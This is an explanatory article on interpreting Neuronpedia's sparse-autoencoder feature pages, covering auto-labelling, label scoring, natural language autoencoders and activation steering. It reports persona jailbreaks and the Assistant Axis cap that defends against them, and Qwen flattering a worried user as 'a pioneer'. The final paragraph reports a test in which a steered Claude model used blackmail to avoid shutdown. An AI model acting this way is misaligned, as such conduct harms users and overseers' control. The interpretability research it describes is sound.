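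One way to limit the problem is to change the SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This removes many weak activations, so a random sample of the remaining ones is more likely to share a single meaning. Another way is to look at examples of every strength. Arnau MarinLlobet and Stefan Heimersheim do this in Weightpedia, a site about individual weights in the weight-sparse transformer, which Lin and colleagues recommend. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change, and show passages from different ranges of that effect. They aim to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters, which is a stricter test than most labels on feature pages have to pass.

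### Promoted and suppressed tokens

The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens do not depend on the corpus, so they are a useful independent check on the passages. They come from a simple calculation:

change in the logit of token t, per unit of strength ≈ wₜ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, as before, and wₜ is the row for token t in the model's output matrix W. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Neuronpedia shows the tokens with the highest and lowest sums. This is the logit lens from the previous section, applied to a feature's direction instead of a whole activation.

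The promoted tokens can differ from the subject of the passages. A Neuronpedia feature labeled "documentation links and related topics" promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" but suppresses "documentation". This fits a feature that is active just after a link to documentation and just before a page title. On this feature's page and some others, the numbers for suppressed tokens have no minus signs, so they look like increases.

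The ten tokens in each list can suggest too narrow a meaning. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, an analysis of GPT-2 Small, the list for feature 89 contained tokens made up of a space and two capital letters, but the full set of logits showed that the feature promoted tokens in capitals generally. The list for feature 4467 had no obvious theme, but separating all the tokens that begin with a space from those that do not showed that the feature promoted the second group. The page's histogram of logits can hint at such a split. It usually has a single hump with a few outliers, but it often has two humps for features that divide the vocabulary in two.

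In the same analysis, suppressed tokens usually made little sense, though there are exceptions. On one Neuronpedia page, all ten suppressed tokens are forms of the word "screen", while the promoted ones are mostly unrelated programming terms, so a reader who looked only at the promoted tokens would miss the pattern.

The size of the numbers depends on the model and the SAE. Neuronpedia has several features for the word "dashboard". One feature's page lists the token "Dashboard" at 2.17, while another's lists it at only 0.10. The second feature could still have a large effect if its typical strengths are much higher. But "Dashboard" barely stands out on its page, because the suppressed tokens, which have no clear theme, go down to −0.08. On the first page, no suppressed token goes below −0.36, so the theme is much clearer.

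The calculation also leaves out what later layers do with the feature, which matters most for features early in the model. The Llama Scope feature discussed above comes from layer 8 of 32 and is labeled "references to community collaboration and interaction". Its promoted tokens include "registr" and "InSeconds", and none of them rises by more than 0.15. These lists are not evidence against the label, because 23 more layers can use the feature before the model produces its output. *Query Lens*, a method from 2026, adds a feature's effects through later parts of the model. It produced consistent groups of tokens for some features whose ordinary lists could not be interpreted.

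### Similar features

Another panel lists the features whose directions are closest to this one, usually within the same SAE. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|)

The result is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It depends only on the angle between them because the calculation divides by their lengths.

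A high similarity may mean that the SAE has split one concept into several features. Sometimes the split is meaningful, for example if one feature covers algebra and another geometry. But *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) warns of splits with no clear boundary, where two features each respond to an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. Each page looks fine by itself, since every passage on it is about mathematics. But a researcher who used one feature to detect mathematics would miss the terms that belong to the other.

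The panel can show such pairs, but a reader has to compare their passages to see whether the division makes sense. NP-Feature-Compare, a free tool by Melissa Wessel, displays two Neuronpedia pages side by side. A whole SAE has far too many pairs to check by hand. Kim and colleagues built their system partly because Neuronpedia offers little guidance on which of its thousands of features to inspect for faults. The system suggests pairs and single features for an expert to judge, then uses a classifier trained on those judgements to sort the rest. They tried it with three experts on an SAE with 16,384 features.

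### The test box

On Neuronpedia, each model needs its own server for live tests, so a page can exist for a model that visitors cannot currently test.

Where the test box works, it is particularly useful for finding what a feature misses. A page can show only passages on which the feature was active, so it leaves out similar passages on which the feature was inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested for such misses with newly generated texts that should have activated each feature. Eight of the features had automatic label scores above 0.9 out of 1, so their pages would have looked convincing, yet none of the new texts activated them.

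For three of the eight, the result may have occurred because the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature. Models often process the start of a text differently from the rest. If a phrase doesn't activate the feature in the test box, a visitor should therefore try again with a few words in front of the phrase before deciding that the label is wrong.

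## How are labels written, scored and searched?

An automatic label depends on the labelling model, the wording of its instructions and the evidence it receives, so Neuronpedia displays a method and a model name under each label. Visitors can request another label for a feature and choose the method and model. Lin warns that visitors have to enable OpenAI's models on their own OpenAI account before using them.

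### Tokens paired with activations

The site's oldest method, oai_token-act-pair, uses a prompt that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues wrote at OpenAI in 2023 to explain GPT-2's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in the course notes *Automated Interpretability* that OpenAI ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and drew its examples for each neuron from the 20 passages that activated it most strongly.

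The labelling model, originally GPT-4, receives each passage as a list with one token per line. Each line also gives the token's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. For the phrase "small and medium enterprises in China", the numbers might be 7, 2, 9, 10, 0 and 0. The model then has to describe in a short phrase what the tokens with high numbers have in common.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that language models have trouble reading these pairs. For Transluce's neuron descriptions, the team instead showed the models ordinary text with brackets around the strongly activating words. A more basic limitation is that the list shows only what activates a feature, not how the feature changes the output.

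Different models can also produce different labels from the same list. On Neuronpedia, feature 3553 in one SAE for Gemma 2B has three labels generated with this prompt. GPT-4o labeled it as names of places, GPT-4o mini as discussions of economic agreements or negotiations, and GPT-4 Turbo as proper nouns for particular cities or geographical features. The passage shown beside all three labels is a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which fits none of them well.

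### Labels for what comes next

Many features relate more to the model's next token than to the token on which they are active. Lin (2025) calls these "say" features in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* and introduces np_max-act-logits, a method that can recognise them. Neuronpedia's documentation page, *np_max-act-logits*, describes the method as an attempt to replicate the one Anthropic used for its attribution graphs.

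The labelling model receives 24 tokens around each peak, which is the token where the feature is strongest. It also receives lists of the peak tokens and the tokens immediately after them, along with the ten tokens the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia asks the model to find a pattern in this material. If the pattern is in the tokens that follow the peaks, the label should be "say" plus the pattern. The instructions rule out padding such as "words related to", and a program tidies the answer afterwards.

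One feature of Gemma 2 2B shows why the extra list helps. With the older prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "bracketed citation numbers within texts", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also described citation numbers. But in all the top passages Lin examined, the token after the peak is "8". The new method produced the label "say 8", which appears on the feature's Neuronpedia page as "say number 8". The list of promoted tokens would not have been enough, because it begins with "Efq", "RenderAtEndOf" and "itſelf".

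For another feature, the promoted tokens did make the right label clear. The older prompt had produced the label "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code". All ten promoted tokens on the feature's Neuronpedia page are city names, including Nairobi, London and Dublin, and the new label is "cities".

Both new labels describe the strongest evidence better than the old ones did, but they probably cover only a small part of each feature's activity. The "8" feature is active on 4.61% of the sampled tokens and the city feature on 3.18%. In ordinary text, "8" and city names come next much less often than that, so most of the activations, presumably weaker ones, must have some other explanation.

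Lin acknowledged that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because the labelling model often receives lists of tokens without their full context, but had not found an example. The 24-token window also restricts context, since it is far shorter than the passages stored for a feature page.

Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* documents an intermediate method from May 2025, which adds the promoted tokens to OpenAI's prompt but not the tokens that follow the peaks. The method's labels include "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness". On one Neuronpedia page, it labeled a feature "technical terms and code-related phrases", while the other two methods connected the feature with places in North Carolina. GPT-4o mini wrote the first label and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the others, so the difference may come from the model rather than the method. On Neuronpedia, the same three methods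 agree on a feature about towns and cities.

### The general explainer

Newer labelling models can reason before they answer, so Neuronpedia made a third method, np_acts-logits-general, which gives the model much the same evidence as np_max-act-logits but fewer instructions and examples. Neuronpedia describes this method as relying more on the model's intelligence. By November 2025, Neuronpedia had used it to refresh the labels for selected layers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

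The results are uneven. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced "browser developer tools" for a feature whose example mentions the React DevTools Profiler, which seems right. It labelled another feature "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", listing examples instead of giving the pattern, "words beginning with Shak". In one case the site saved the model's entire working as the label, which runs to hundreds of words and breaks off before reaching a conclusion. In that text the model repeats some of its instructions, which were to write a label of 3 to 20 words and to name a pattern without listing tokens.

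Some labels written with np_max-act-logits also contain such leftovers. On one Neuronpedia page, a label from GPT-5 mini includes the note "Method used: 2" and the reason for choosing that method.

| Method | What the labelling model receives | Label requested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Top passages, with an activation for each token | A description of what activates the feature | "bracketed citation numbers within texts" |
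| np_max-act-logits | Text around peaks, peak tokens, following tokens, promoted tokens | A very short phrase, with "say" for predictions | "say number 8" |
| np_acts-logits-general | Much the same evidence, with fewer instructions | 3 to 20 words naming a pattern | "browser developer tools" |

Short labels fit better on a crowded screen, but they can leave out what a reader needs. On Neuronpedia, the general explainer labelled one Gemma 3 27B feature "explain or show". GPT-5, using OpenAI's older prompt, described the same feature as the part of a user's request that asks for an explanation in a particular style or format, such as one simplified for a child. GPT-5's label could still be wrong, but it is specific enough for a visitor to test.

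### Strong passages or a wider sample

All three methods rely on the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested sampling passages across the full range of activation strengths instead. They gave 40 passages per feature to Llama 3.1 70B, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed below.

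For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Predictions of which passages activated the feature were 93% accurate with the second label, compared with 74% with the first.

For a feature about food, the label written from the strongest passages clearly described food and leftovers and was 89% accurate, while the label written from a sample across the whole range of strengths vaguely described words near prepositions and articles and was 54% accurate, little better than guessing. On average the wider sample gave better scores, but the test passages also came from the whole range, which favours labels written from it. Paulo and colleagues released their labels for several sets of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B features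 in collaboration with Neuronpedia.

### Scoring by simulation

A label is useful if someone who has only the label can predict when the feature will be active. Simulation, the OpenAI method that the Neuronpedia game used, gives this task to a second language model. The simulator predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

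r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For a passage of five tokens, the numbers might be:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
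| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The averages are 2.4 and 2.8. The numerator is 54.4, and the two sums under the root are 51.2 and 68.8, so r = 54.4 / √(51.2 × 68.8) ≈ 0.92. The score is high even though the simulator predicted some activity on token 4, where there was none, and only half the real activity on token 5.

If the simulator instead predicted 10 for token 3 and zero for everything else, it would miss token 5 completely but still score about 0.88. A label that leaves out a weaker second meaning can therefore score well. The correlation also does not depend on scale, so halving all the predictions would not change it.

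Features are inactive on most text, so a random sample of passages may contain no activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the feature most strongly. In Transluce's version, Choi and colleagues used the 20 passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. A high score on such a mixture does not show that a label works for weak activations, because the mixture contains few of them.

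Even on this generous measure, OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for only a little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the explanations with the most confident scores.

Scores are more clearly useful for choosing between labels. Choi and colleagues used a language model to generate many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. One neuron was active on words in English, Russian and Italian with no obvious connection in meaning. Some descriptions missed the pattern, including one about technical information and official documentation that scored 0.01. Another captured it by listing fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86.

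OpenAI also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs. The score depends on how much this changes the model's predictions, compared with replacing the activations with their average. It measures how well the label captures what affects the output. Atkinson and Feucht note that OpenAI mostly used the correlation score because ablation took a lot of compute.

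### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two easier tests in July 2024. In one, called detection, a language model reads a label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. One prompt in the later paper by Paulo and colleagues has a label about American football positions, especially the tight end. The model should answer 1 for a passage about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

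EleutherAI first tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages that did not. A model that always answered 1 (activating) would get 50 of the 70 right, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore averaged the accuracies for the two groups, which gives such a model 50%.

Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The scoring model reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature, and in others they are picked at random.

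Fuzzing and detection can give very different scores for the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could recognise a marked "is" as correct. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because nearly any passage might contain such a verb and the label does not narrow down the context. They therefore recommend using more than one test. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

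Both tests score broad labels too highly when the inactive passages are random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop", so the tests will rarely expose the mistake. A better test would include passages with "stop" in other contexts.

A label with a high detection score can also produce many false alarms in practice. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and the scoring model correctly classifies 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.95. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the model would flag 95 of the 100 active ones and about 5,000 inactive ones, so about 98% of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

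Labels that describe a feature's effect on the output, such as "say 8", are hard to score by detection. The scoring model has to work out whether the original model would predict an 8, which is much harder than spotting an 8 in the passage, so an accurate label can get a low score. Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring for such features. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier for another model to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some of them have a clear effect on the output but no simple pattern in the input.

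Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the label. A strong simulator may guess correctly despite a poor description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to how researchers set up the process. Under its own simulation prompt, the simulator gives one number per text, whereas under OpenAI's it gives one per token. Two scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

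### What scoring costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the following costs in 2024, with 100 test passages per feature:

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulating all tokens at once is cheaper because the simulator processes the passage only once. This method requires probabilities that providers of leading closed models do not supply, so anyone using such a model must pay for the slower version. EleutherAI's first estimate for detection or fuzzing was much lower, at $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini, but it covered only five passages per feature.

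Writing the labels with Llama cost about $200 per million features. At 2024 prices, labelling 50 million features would cost $10,000, and scoring them by detection would cost $294,000. Model prices have changed since, but testing a label thoroughly will still cost far more than writing it because the scoring model has to read many more passages.

This probably explains why scores are rare on feature pages. Neuronpedia's pages for the "8" feature, the "cities" feature and five others examined for comparison have 18 labels in total, none with a displayed score. Seven pages are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, and some were chosen because they have several labels. Where no score is shown, visitors have to judge a label from the passages and the test box.

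### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Neuronpedia added in May 2026 describe activations without reading any example passages. Each NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the two models train together on many activations to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

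Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude. After that, the verbalizer earns a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer to the original. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

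FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A pair that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The pairs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 before the reward stage.

A description can score well without being true. The verbalizer can confabulate, or make false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The false details usually fit the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so they trust repeated themes more than specific details.

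They could check these claims against the passage, but a claim about what the model is "thinking" is harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because it might still reflect something in the model's computation.

One experiment shows that the descriptions can contain information the model uses. Before Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyme with "rabbit", the verbalizer's description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

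Neuronpedia offers natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried using one to label SAE features by giving the verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation. Some of the descriptions matched the feature's top passages. They did not know why this worked and advised treating the result with great caution. The method is attractive because the verbalizer is cheaper than a leading commercial model, and nobody has to decide which passages to show it or how to word the instructions.

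They also tried three ways of scoring existing labels:

| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nla_reconstructor | The activation reconstructed from the label, and the feature's direction | Poor: scores were almost always very low |
| nla_verbalizer | The wording of the label, and the verbalizer's whole description | Acceptable |
| nla_verbalizer_last | The wording of the label, and the last paragraph of that description | Slightly better |

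Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error in the reconstructor method. A likely cause is that the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, each the sum of a baseline and many features, while a feature's direction is only one part of that sum. Using the last paragraph helps because these NLAs describe the wider context first and the token itself in the last paragraph. An NLA that ordered its descriptions differently would need a different rule.

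The two methods that worked measure agreement between two pieces of text, not whether the feature is active where the label predicts. If the verbalizer confabulates, a correct label can score low, and two descriptions that share a mistake can score high. Simulation and detection avoid this problem because they compare the label with real activations.

### Searching by label or by sentence

Label search, one of Neuronpedia's two ways to search features, compares the meaning of a visitor's query with that of each label, so a search for "towns" can find a feature labelled "cities". It works well for someone who can name a concept but has no example text. However, it does not use the features' activations, so its results are only as accurate as the labels.

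The variety of labelling methods adds some confusion. Neuronpedia lists a Llama 3.1 8B feature labelled "say", which refers to the word "say" in reported speech. The label comes from Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, a simpler method that leaves out the promoted tokens. In the label "say 8", however, "say" means that the feature predicts what comes next.

The other kind, search via inference, runs the visitor's text through the model and returns the features most active on it, so it can find features whose labels are wrong or missing. Neuronpedia demonstrates it with a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, using Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small. The default ranking orders features by their highest activation on any token. When the visitor selects only the words "Great Expectations", the site ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens, and the top result becomes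 a feature that is active on "Great".

A label search for "Great Expectations" would probably return different features. It would rank labels about novels, Dickens or hopes highly because they are close to the query in meaning. The "Great" feature would come first only if its label were the closest match.

A sentence search can also miss the "8" feature. The feature activates most strongly on the token before the 8, so a visitor who enters a citation is more likely to find it by selecting that token than by selecting the "8" itself. A label search for "predicts the number 8" should find the feature directly, but only because of its newer label. With only the older labels, the visitor would have had to search for citation numbers.

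In April 2025, Neuronpedia added "TopK Search By Token" for longer texts. It lists the strongest features on each token and by default ranks features by how many tokens activate them. This default would place a feature with a strength of 5 on 14 words above one with a strength of 30 on a single word, whereas ranking by strength would do the opposite. The more frequent feature is more likely to reflect the subject of the whole text. In Lin's example, a passage about the Magna Carta, the top feature was active on 14 tokens and was labelled "historical references".

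Features that are active on almost all text can crowd out such results, so visitors can hide features above a chosen density. They can also hide the marker at the start of the text, where activations are often extremely high. However, the density filter can hide the feature a visitor is looking for. Lin had to raise the limit to find the feature for words beginning with z, because that feature is more general and so is active on more text than one for a single word like "zebra". This search covers only one SAE at a time, so a visitor who does not know which layer contains a feature may have to repeat the search for each layer.

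## What happens when a visitor steers a model in the browser?

Neuronpedia's steering page works much like "Golden Gate Claude", a May 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet until the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors to Neuronpedia can strengthen any feature of a model that the site's servers can run.

### From slider to reply

According to Neuronpedia's guide, *Steering*, a visitor first chooses a model, then finds a feature by searching the labels or entering its number, and sets a strength with a slider. The choice of feature determines the layer, because each SAE on the site covers one layer. Visitors can also upload their own direction, such as the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, but then they have to specify the layer. The guide's example is a "dinosaurs" vector for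 layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with a default strength of 44.

When the visitor sends a message, the server produces one reply from the unchanged model and another with this change at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation for one token, v is the direction (for an SAE feature, the dᵢ of earlier sections), and α is the strength. The next layer receives h′ instead of h, so the change affects all later layers, but the model's weights stay the same. The server repeats the addition for every token except special tokens, which it includes only if the visitor ticks a box.

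The default reply appears on the left and the steered one on the right. The two can differ even when the feature has no effect, because models normally pick each token partly at random from the likely ones. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this randomness by making the model always pick the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a visitor should compare several pairs of replies before attributing a difference to the feature.

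### Adding, removing, clamping and capping

Unlike addition, other operations depend on how strongly the direction is already present. Suppose v has length 1, and let p = h · v be the amount of the direction in the activation. The table shows what happens to two tokens, one with p = 5 and one with p = 12.

| Operation | New p | Token with p = 5 | Token with p = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add with α = 10 | p + 10 | 15 | 22 |
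| Add with α = −10 | p − 10 | −5 | 2 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap with a minimum of 8 | p or 8, whichever is larger | 8 | 12 |

All five leave the rest of h unchanged. The documentation for steerkit, a small steering library, describes clamping as more predictable than addition because the result doesn't depend on the previous value.

Neuronpedia steers by addition by default, but it also offers a projection cap and a method that multiplies p by the strength. Setting the slider to 0 changes nothing under addition but removes the direction entirely under multiplication. The guide describes a negative strength as removing the feature, but under addition it subtracts a fixed amount, which can be too little or too much. In the second row of the table, for example, the subtraction leaves some of the direction in one token and pushes the other past zero.

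### Why too much strength ruins the text

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude rated each reply from 0 to 100 for being both coherent and pirate-like.

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech |
| About 0.5 | Full pirate style, with a sharp rise in the rating |
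| 0.6 | Most facts correct, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong, but still a high rating |

The rating stayed high because nobody had asked Claude to check the facts. A visitor who judges a steered reply by its style could also miss factual errors. The curve covers only one feature and one question, and Goodfire's units differ from Neuronpedia's, so a setting of 0.5 may not work as well elsewhere. Goodfire withdrew the demo and its API in February 2026.

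At higher strengths, the text breaks down. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 with a feature that promotes the word "hair". At a well-chosen strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but at a high strength it wrote "hair" over and over.

If steering raises one token's logit by 10, that token becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. The server applies the same steering at every step, so the model can output that token every time.

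The added vector can also weaken the original activation, because layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it. If αv is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, rescaling leaves h at about 32% of its usual size. Since h holds what the model has computed about the prompt, this may be why the facts about the galaxy were wrong while the sentences still read well, although Goodfire considered the cause unknown.

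The usable range also depends on the concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports the results of steering a model towards each of seven types of question. The match with the target improved as the strength rose, but fluency and formatting got worse at large strengths. The best match was above 0.9 for four of the types but only about 0.6 for the worst.

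### The Assistant Axis

Capping can limit this damage because it changes an activation only when the activation leaves a chosen range. Neuronpedia's main example is a January 2026 demonstration, made with Anthropic, that is meant to keep a chatbot from slipping out of its normal character.

The direction comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. A second model picked out the replies that fully adopted the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and calculated, at every layer:

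Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average over the roles

A high value of h · v on this axis means the model is close to its default character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one of these, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

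Drifting away from the assistant persona is not harmful in itself, and angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant. But Qwen's position on the axis after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn.

The cap sets a minimum, τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If h · v is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If h · v is 5 and τ is 8, the term is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the value to 8. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which is roughly the assistant's average. Capping one layer was not enough to have a useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

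The researchers tested the cap on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model a harmful persona, and without a cap they worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the attempts working. The researchers chose this setting after comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so the result probably somewhat overstates how well the cap works.

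Neuronpedia's version shows the default and capped Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Visitors can replay saved conversations, including one that refers to self-harm, or write their own and share the result. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invite visitors to try to break the cap, which they call "not unbreakable".

Visitors may want to try another language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two English runs. English was the only language in which the model's average default state was above the English cap. In the other 30, the cap would alter the model's ordinary behaviour,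 and it would push hardest in the languages with the least text on the web.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because Lu and colleagues set τ so close to the English average that a small shift is enough to fall below it. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether capping makes replies in those languages worse. They did find that the English axis still works in other languages when they add it instead of capping with it. Across nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful replies only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

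### When does a feature that detects a concept also produce it?

Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, not what the feature makes the model write, so a visitor who searches for "hair" and strengthens the first result may not get text about hair.

Arad and colleagues measured the input and output roles separately for features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, sampling 100 features from each layer. Their input score, which uses example passages from Neuronpedia, is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that also appear among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how likely the promoted tokens became.

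Few features had high scores on both measures. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third had the opposite pattern. The "hair" feature, in layer 22, had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. A layer-8 feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up far enough made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had been the previous word. The feature therefore did affect the output, but by acting as evidence about the preceding text.

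Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of promoted tokens in the steered text. Some of that gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of tokens. The improvement varied more on AxBench, where a filter with a lower threshold raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

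Goodfire, by contrast, found SAEs from around the middle of a model best for steering. Both findings may be right, because Arad and colleagues counted particular words, and a style such as pirate speech doesn't depend on any one word. Some features may not be tied to recognisable words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that affect which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, an effect that lists of tokens cannot show.

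Two features with similar passages and promoted tokens can behave differently. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features for "green", A and B, in one of Anthropic's models. Both were active when the researchers asked for the colour of grass in one word. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A changed nothing.

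Features A and B differed in the later features they fed. The researchers ranked these later features by connection strength, adjusted for how often the two connected features are active together. Feature A mostly fed features about hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages, while feature B fed features about naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

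Goel and colleagues went on to assemble ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the result as follows:

score = (rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

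| What Opus received about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first two rows cover the main evidence on an ordinary feature page, and choosing a feature from that evidence was barely better than guessing. In a group of four, the correct feature would rank about 2.4 on average with the top passages alone and 2.1 with all the evidence, compared with 2.5 by chance. Goel and colleagues chose the groups because the features looked alike, so feature pages should be more useful for a typical choice. Ten groups are also too few to say much about the size of the improvement, and the Anthropic team asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

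The same method picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was a fictional scenario in which the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which it normally refused to do. Strengthening the feature whose connections suggested acting on desperation led the model to use blackmail. None of the other desperation features had that effect.

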